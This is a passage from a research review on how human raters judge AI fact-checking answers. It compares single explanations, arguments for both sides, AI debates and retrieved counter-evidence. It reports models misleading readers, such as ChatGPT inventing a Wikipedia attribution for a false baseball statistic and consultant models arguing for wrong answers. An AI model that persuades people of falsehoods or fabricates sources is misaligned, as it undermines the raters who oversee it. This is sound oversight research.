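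A model could instead warn that the sources conflict. The best procedure in the Tribunal study recognised only 7 of 45 conflicting claims, and according to the study, no system in a recent AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on this category. AVeriTeC's category also includes cherry-picked claims, which can be literally true, so models may do better on plain contradictions like those in the Pogba reports. Models may also give false warnings, since annotators in Ge and colleagues' study confirmed fewer than half of the conflicts that GPT-4 flagged.

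The case for showing the passages themselves is stronger, because a model sometimes labels individual passages correctly even when its overall verdict is wrong. For example, given the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the 9B judge correctly marked a passage as refuting it but gave "supported" as its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues tested ten models on identical evidence and found 27 replies in which the verdict contradicted every confident passage label. In 19 of them, the passage labels matched the correct answer. All 27 replies had already failed a consistency check, so they don't show how accurate passage labels are in general.

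Showing passages doesn't make up for a poor search. With the full web archives, the single search returned every annotator-cited page for only 6 of 99 AVeriTeC claims.

Seeing the passages does let the rater catch some mistakes that a model misses. A rater who saw only "refuted" beside the vegan claim would have no reason to doubt that verdict, but one who read the quotation about React 365 would probably see that it had nothing to do with animals.

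## Experiments in which people see arguments for both sides

A rater who reads the React 365 quotation will probably notice the mistake, but people don't always weigh evidence well. Several experiments have tested how well they do by showing people a case for a claim and a case against it, then comparing their judgments with known answers. Language models wrote the arguments, so the experiments test counter-evidence retrieval only indirectly.

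### ChatGPT argues for and against

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose writers used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people.

The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a dense retriever had found for each claim. A third saw a short explanation, written by ChatGPT from those paragraphs, of whether the claim was true. A fourth saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the paragraphs and the single explanation.

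ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table splits every group's results by whether that explanation was right, even for groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
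| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

People judged claims less accurately with a wrong explanation from ChatGPT than with no help. Showing them arguments for both sides prevented this, but their accuracy was 56%, little better than guessing. When ChatGPT's explanation was right, showing both sides lowered accuracy by 14 points. Both differences were statistically significant, though each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

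### Why people lost accuracy when ChatGPT was right

People who saw one explanation could simply accept its verdict, but those who saw two had to decide which to believe, and ChatGPT could make a false claim sound convincing. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT correctly said that he ranks fifth when refuting the claim, but when supporting it, repeated that he ranks third and falsely attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers in this group had no paragraphs to check the attribution against.

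In 42% of the explanations for their choices, people compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, they noted that both sides gave the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes agreed with a claim it was supposed to refute, which showed readers that it couldn't make a good case against the claim. It also sometimes made bad arguments, such as when it tried to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It counted proposed missions as visits and said that having 14 moons contradicted the claim.

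Unlike the single-explanation group, the group that saw both arguments never saw ChatGPT's own verdict, so some of the improvement from 35% to 56% may come from hiding the verdict. Raters always see the AI system's answer, so adding an opposing argument might help them less.

### How often the AI must be wrong

Whether showing both sides improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $p$ is the share of claims on which the single explanation is wrong, the two displays are equally good when

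$$0.87(1-p) + 0.35p = 0.73(1-p) + 0.56p$$

This gives $p = 0.14/0.35 = 0.40$. If these rates held, showing both sides would beat a single explanation only when the AI was wrong more than 40% of the time. The same calculation for retrieved paragraphs gives 0.08/0.27, or about 30%.

ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, which is below both thresholds. At that rate, the formula gives an accuracy of about 76% with the single explanation, 69% with both arguments and 74% with the paragraphs. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of claims, the gap between one explanation and both arguments would widen to 12 points.

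The 40% threshold is a rough estimate. It would be 29% if the true loss on right explanations were 10 points and the true gain on wrong ones were 25, and 51% if the loss were 18 and the gain 17. The rates may also differ for other models or tasks. A newer model might argue more persuasively for a false claim, and people who know that an AI system is usually right may follow it more readily.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong goal for a rater. A developer who uses ratings for training might consider approving a wrong answer much worse than rejecting a right one. At ChatGPT's error rate of 22%, showing both sides would be the better choice if approving a wrong answer were more than about 2.4 times as bad.

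### Generated opposition and retrieved opposition

A language model can write an opposing argument for almost any claim, true or false. If the "against" column always contains one, the rater can learn only from the argument's quality, not from its presence. A search for counter-evidence sometimes finds nothing, so finding a passage is itself informative, as the calculation based on professional fact-checks showed.

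A retrieved passage also has an author and a date, and a rater can open its source. It may still be wrong, but the system didn't invent it. The false statement that Torre ranks third came from a model told to explain why the claim was true. Telling a model to oppose a true claim could likewise lead it to invent something.

One advantage of generated arguments is that they can include reasoning no search could return. When no page directly contradicts a claim, fact-checkers often refute it by exposing a bad assumption, as with the shark claim. If a model making this kind of argument also has to quote its evidence, the rater can check at least part of it.

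### Debates about COVID-19

Si and colleagues gave each side one short text, without the chance to reply that a debate allows. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debates on 121 claims about COVID-19, which experts had labelled true or false using journal articles.

Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. Participants with mainstream views could still answer wrongly. For example, someone who believes that masks work could misjudge a claim about how well homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

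Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing reference material, and a human judge could question either of them in each round. In the comparison condition, called "consultancy", a single copy argued for an assigned side and answered the judge's questions. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the consultant was wrong about half the time. The judges assessed each claim before and after the conversation, in 448 sessions of each type.

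| Participants | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The advantage differed between groups because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptical group more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant, and neither was the interaction between belief and type of conversation.

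Debate made people less likely to abandon right answers than consultancy did. In the mainstream group, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, although they were overconfident after both.

The comparison with consultancy flatters debate, because few developers would release an AI system that was wrong half the time. The published counts make it possible to separate the two cases. People were right in 84% of sessions with a right consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one, close to the 87% and 35% for ChatGPT's single explanations. If those rates held at other error levels, debate's 70.1% would beat the consultant only when

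$$0.84(1-p) + 0.37p < 0.701$$

which is when the consultant was wrong more than about 30% of the time. At ChatGPT's error rate of 22%, people would have been right about 74% of the time with the consultant, more often than with the debate.

### Two arguments before a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic comparison, with a model that was right on exactly three of every four questions. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5 before deciding, and half first read model-written arguments for both answers.

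Raters who read the arguments finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for those who didn't. But accuracy did not improve significantly more in one group than in the other. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer, although doing that would not show a developer which answers are wrong.

The arguments made people less deferential to the model. The conversation multiplied the average odds that people gave the model's answer by about 5 without the arguments and by about 3 with them. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 83% without the arguments and about 74% with them.

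When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Unlike Si and colleagues, they found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. One possible reason is that people in this experiment could still ask the model for its answer, so the two arguments added information without hiding that answer.

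However, the arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall. People who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in a model that was usually right, which improved their scores. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper, caution that these results are weak evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debates with several turns.

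### A newer model and less familiar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They tested 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each person in the main debate condition read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

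Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, which again argued for an assigned side, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group's low starting point also makes its gain look larger, because accuracy that starts below 50% tends to rise toward 50%, but not past it, when some people change their answers at random.

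Combining several people's judgments looked promising. Carro and colleagues grouped their participants and took majority votes, which were right 43% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A developer with several raters might therefore get better results by collecting their judgments separately.

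Confidence also predicted accuracy. In the combined data from two of the conditions, 61% of all judgments after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could give less weight to hesitant judgments, but would then have fewer ratings to use.

### Explanations that compare two choices

"Contrastive explanation" can also mean an explanation of why an AI system chose one option over another. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested such explanations with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, with help from a simulated AI system whose recommendations were right on about 71% of tasks.

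Some people saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's exercise recommendation, and others saw how the recommended exercise compared with the one a layperson would probably choose. Accuracy was 58% with the ordinary explanation and 56% with the comparison, and both groups followed 58% of the wrong recommendations. But the comparison helped people learn. On later tasks without AI, those who had seen the comparison scored 47%, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations.

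The comparisons didn't reduce over-reliance because, when the system recommended the wrong exercise, the researchers compared it with another wrong one. This can't happen with a true-or-false claim, because if the AI is wrong, the opposite side is right. But if an AI system gives the wrong year for a treaty, a generated alternative could easily be another wrong year.

### Why the results differ

The next table compares the experiments. The both-sides figure for Si and colleagues comes from the break-even formula.

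| Study | Accuracy before help or without it | With one-sided help | With both sides | How often the one-sided AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 59% | 74% | About 69% | 22% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 69% | 73% | 25% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 31% | 58% | 56% | 29% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% | 51% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% | About 50% |

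Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how reliable the one-sided help was (last column). Showing both sides helped most clearly in the two studies where one-sided help was wrong about half the time. In the other three, one-sided help was more reliable, and adding the other side made a smaller difference or lowered accuracy.

The difficulty of the claims matters too. An argument can help only if it tells people something new that they are able to judge. One Lojban question in a later experiment by Recchia and colleagues depended on whether "klaku" or "krixa" means "cry". A model could output either answer, and a reader without a dictionary couldn't tell which was right. Claims about COVID-19 are easier to reason about, and most people already know something about the subject.

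Access to sources can let readers check such arguments. The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' study cited reference material, but the people who read ChatGPT's two arguments about Joe Torre had nothing to check them against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that, with one-sided answers, explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers and sources reduced it.

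Debaters may also know things that the judge doesn't. Several studies gave debaters a long text that the judge couldn't read in full and asked the judge questions about it. Rahman and colleagues cite one in which people judging debates between language models were up to 88% accurate. This setting favours debate because a quotation from the text can settle the question. A rater checking a claim on the open web often has no single text that contains the answer.

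Even so, debates about a text don't always help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes early experiments in which people wrote the arguments. Neither one nor two turns of debate significantly improved judges' accuracy.

Interaction might explain some of the difference, because Rahman and colleagues' judges could ask about weak points and the debaters could respond to each other. But people in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition only read a finished transcript, and their accuracy still rose. None of these experiments compared the same debates with and without questions from the judge, so it is unclear whether interaction helps.

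Debate also relies on the true side being easier to argue. When ChatGPT failed to make a case against a true claim, that helped the reader. But a model that rates a false claim as true may argue for it well and against it badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured, although the judge was a language model rather than a person.

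Si and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Seeing arguments for both sides, rather than the claim alone, raised people's accuracy by 12 points on claims that ChatGPT got right and by 7 points on claims it got wrong. The samples are too small to be sure that the two gains differ. If they do, a model that argues against its own answer will help a rater less when that answer is wrong.

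## Experiments in which people read passages and search results that disagree

A language model told to argue both sides of a claim produces one argument for each, but a search may return eight pages that agree and two that don't, and the eight may be wrong. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) tested how people respond to such mixed results. They asked 60 university students whether each of ten medical treatments helps, doesn't help or has inconclusive evidence behind it. According to Cochrane Reviews, which combine the results of medical trials, five of the treatments work and five don't.

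Each student judged two treatments without help. For each of the other eight, the student got a page of ten search results to open and read. Either eight results were correct and two incorrect, or the reverse, and the first correct result was at the top or in third place. The table shows what the students decided, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| What students saw | First correct result | Right | Opposite of the truth | "Inconclusive" |
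|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | None | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Eight correct, two incorrect | Top | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Eight correct, two incorrect | Third | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| Two correct, eight incorrect | Top | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Two correct, eight incorrect | Third | 23% | 41% | 36% |

Students did worse with mostly incorrect search results than with no results, even though two of the ten results contradicted the others and one of those two was always in the first three. The two correct results may still have helped a little, since no student saw a page of ten incorrect results for comparison.

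Real search results can be just as lopsided. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a major search engine where 81% of the first ten results about a treatment presented it as helpful and only 7% as unhelpful. For some treatments, the researchers themselves couldn't find eight pages that called the treatment unhelpful, so they used pages about side effects or possible harm, which are weaker evidence that it doesn't work.

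The effect depended on what people thought beforehand. Half the students who judged cinnamon for diabetes unaided knew that it doesn't help, but none of those who saw mostly incorrect results got this right. Caffeine does help asthma, which only 8% knew unaided. With mostly incorrect results the figure rose to 25%, perhaps because the two correct pages told people something they hadn't considered. (These are small groups, with 12 students judging each treatment unaided and 24 seeing each kind of page.)

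Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) reexamined the click records in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*. Among students who saw mostly incorrect results, those who opened a correct page last were right 41% of the time, compared with 18% of those who opened an incorrect page last. The first page opened made less difference: 29% were right if it was correct and 21% if it was incorrect. These results don't establish that showing counter-evidence last would help, because students may have stopped reading once they reached a page they believed, and nobody had asked them about their beliefs before they started.

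### Searching for a false story can make it more believable

The students in that experiment read pages that researchers had picked for them. People checking a news story usually run their own search, as media literacy courses often advise. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found in five experiments that searching can increase belief in false stories. Scimex's summary for journalists, *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, reports that in one experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, and 30 in 100 people would believe a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching.

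The increase was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. According to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*, more than a third of participants came across misinformation when they looked for more detail on a false or misleading article. In about one in ten attempts, people searched for the article's headline or web address, and more than half of those searches returned more misinformation. One article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that low-quality news sites use and others don't. Searching for that phrase is likely to return those sites, which is an extreme case of the narrow searching that Leung and Urminsky studied.

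People's queries determined the quality of their results, so this comparison can't show how much the results themselves changed beliefs. Someone who types "engineered famine" may already be inclined to believe that a famine was engineered. Still, the overall effect of encouraging people to search doesn't depend on this comparison.

Aslett and colleagues report that searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but they found inconsistent evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream sources. Searching therefore seems to have made stories from low-quality sources more believable whether or not they were true, possibly because finding a story in several places feels like confirmation.

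### Do people open the evidence?

Counter-evidence can't help a rater who never looks at it, and people rarely follow links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the sources beside an AI answer. The researchers instead put the documents in the same window, hidden behind boxes that opened with a click.

Each of their 208 participants saw eight claims from DRUID, the set of fact-checked claims that Hagström and colleagues built. Beside each claim were a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents it had used. People could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's certainty, and a third got neither. The verdict was wrong for half the claims, and the model was certain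 as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the group without explanations, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations apparently replace some of the reading. People who trusted the system more used the evidence less often in their decisions (correlation −0.29), which is a worry because they are the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict.

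People used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. They also used it more often when the model was certain (63%) than when it wasn't (47%), although the model's certainty did not indicate whether the verdict was right. The explanations made no significant difference. People used 39% of wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation of the certainty and 36% when they saw neither.

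Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from misleading people. That is plausible, and some participants described spotting errors by comparing the explanations with the documents. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having worked out the right answer.

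The team first asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. In early trials, people focused on the documents and paid little attention to the model, so the team changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Those changes suited a study of reliance on AI, but a developer who wants raters to judge claims from the evidence might prefer the original version.

### Three paragraphs, a full article or an explanation

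Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared evidence with explanations more directly. They had 162 people check 15 answers that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers altered about 30% of the answers to make them wrong, for example by changing a study's location from Scotland to Alberta, Canada. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the answer, and a third saw only an explanation by a language model.

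Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But the groups made very different mistakes. If $c$ is the share of right answers that people accepted and $d$ is the share of wrong answers that they caught, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7c + 0.3d \qquad \text{acceptance} = 0.7c + 0.3(1-d)$$

People who saw the three paragraphs were accurate 83.1% of the time and accepted 64.7% of the answers. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.184 = 0.3(2$d$ − 1), so $d$ is about 0.81. The table's last two columns come from this calculation and are approximate.

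| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

People who saw only an explanation accepted nearly every answer, including about 60% of the wrong ones. The set-up probably made this worse, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model's explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong answer despite these instructions. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped people more.

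Nobody in that group could look at the article. That may be why explanations did so much harm here and so little in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where people could open the documents with a click, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

The three paragraphs are the closest thing in these experiments to retrieved counter-evidence. The software found them by searching the article for the words of its own answer, even when that answer was wrong. This method can work poorly on the open web, but here there was only one short article to search, so a query about Alberta could still return the paragraph that mentioned Scotland.

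People also rejected more right answers when they saw the paragraphs than when they saw the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that some people rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. In an exploratory analysis, the differences in acceptance were larger for answers that summarised a finding or listed several items, which three paragraphs may cover only in part.

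As in the experiments with ChatGPT's arguments, the best display depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the rates in the table held at other error levels, the three paragraphs would give higher overall accuracy than an explanation would only when more than about 26% of answers were wrong. The threshold was about 30% for the retrieved paragraphs in Si and colleagues' experiment. A developer who cares mainly about catching wrong answers would choose the paragraphs at any error rate.

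### Clicking on the other side

Most raters will have no strong opinions about capercaillie, the grouse in one of those articles. But people with strong opinions on a topic may avoid passages that contradict their views, and two experiments on debated topics examined what such people click.

In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) recruited 1,321 people who had an opinion on zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networking sites. Each person went through three pages of search results and had to click on at least three results per page. The table shows what happened on the first page for four arrangements in which half the results agreed with the person's opinion.

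| Order of results | Clicks on agreeing results | People who clicked on both sides | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing results first | 65% | 67% | 3.8 |
| Balanced | 50% | 93% | 4.0 |
| Opposing results first | 48% | 91% | 5.3 |
| Strongly agreeing results obscured | 21% | 62% | 3.5 |

Compared with a balanced order, putting opposing results first made people click more but had little other effect. Wang and Liu think people were looking further down the page for results they agreed with. Obscuring the agreeing results changed what people read, but many then saw only opposing results.

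None of this had a clear effect on opinions. People's views moved towards neutral by an average of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, mostly after the first page. The shift did not differ significantly between the sets of pages they saw. Some of it may be unrelated to the search results, since people who start near the end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle. Like most debated questions, these had no right answer to compare people's views with.

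Cau and Tintarev (2024) tested labels as well as order in *Navigating the Thin Line*. Their 257 participants had strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. They saw search results that were either fairly balanced or slanted against their own view, and half also saw labels marking each result as for, against or neutral. The researchers measured the diversity of clicks with the Shannon index, which is 0 when someone clicks on only one kind of result and rises as the clicks spread more evenly.

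People who saw slanted results clicked on more opposing pages than people who saw balanced results, but their clicks were less varied, with an average index of 0.28 compared with 0.47. Labels raised the index from 0.32 to 0.43, but this effect fell short of the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The effect passed the threshold when the researchers left out the 49 people who hadn't clicked on anything.

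That second analysis needs caution because the labels may have affected who clicked. Labels also make it as easy to find results that agree with one's view as results that oppose it, and the gain came partly from people clicking on more agreeing results and fewer neutral ones.

About 65% of those 49 people had seen slanted results. If the groups were equal in size, roughly one in four people gave up without clicking when the results opposed their views, and one in eight when the results were balanced. Cau and Tintarev suggest a backfire effect, in which people react to opposing evidence by rejecting it. But the term usually means that people become surer of their belief, which is different from giving up on a search, and *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* notes that recent studies question whether the effect can be reproduced. Some participants may have wanted to finish, since the pay was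 fixed and they could move on after a minute.

Developers can avoid much of this with raters by printing the opposing passage on the screen or requiring raters to open it, so that seeing it doesn't depend on a choice to click. It would still be unclear how much weight raters give the passage.

### One weak passage beside one strong one

The Cochrane Review that Pogacar and colleagues used found that sealants prevent tooth decay. A two-column display might put that review beside a sceptical blog post and make a settled question look open, which journalists call false balance. The power-posing problem is the reverse, because there the AI system cites the weaker evidence.

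The students' "inconclusive" answers give some indirect evidence on whether a few dissenting pages make settled questions look open. When eight results were correct and two were wrong, about 26% of answers were "inconclusive", compared with 37% among students who saw no results. So two wrong pages among ten didn't leave students more unsure than seeing no results did. Ten correct pages might have left even fewer unsure, but nobody tested that.

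However, the position of the wrong pages may matter. When the two wrong pages were at the top of the same mixture, the share of decisions that were the opposite of the truth rose from 6% to 13%. Across both mixtures, the effect of position on such decisions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

These students could also see that most of the results agreed. A display with one passage in each column removes that clue, so raters have to judge the strength of each passage from its text, and they may do this badly. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their documents, and some participants tried to guess which were reputable from the writing, most often by looking for statistics. Raters who do the same could overrate a weak passage that is full of numbers.

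The usual response to false balance is to state where the weight of the evidence lies. For power posing, the statement might be that one small experiment found a rise in testosterone and four later studies did not.

But counting search results is a poor way to write the statement. The search-engine analysis suggests that a count of the first ten pages would often heavily favour an ineffective treatment. The students who all got cinnamon wrong had in effect seen such a count, with eight pages supporting the wrong answer. Where a systematic review exists, a statement based on it would be much safer. A language model could also write the statement from the retrieved studies, but the rater would then have another AI claim to check.

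None of these experiments tested whether such a statement makes people more accurate. Cau and Tintarev included a simple version, an overview of the stances in the results, with their labelled pages, but they measured clicks and didn't test the overview separately from the labels.

None of these experiments showed raters an AI answer with supporting citations, gave half of them retrieved passages against it as well, and compared how often each group was right. The students in Pogacar and colleagues' experiment had no AI answer to judge. Warren and colleagues gave everyone the same documents. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the three paragraphs replaced other evidence instead of adding to it.

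Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that raters catch 74% of wrong answers with supporting citations alone, and that counter-evidence raises this to 81%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need to judge about 550 wrong answers. If 30% of the answers were wrong, each group would need about 1,850 judgments in total, and probably more, because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other. Judgments of the right answers would show how often raters reject a true claim because something appeared in the "against" column.
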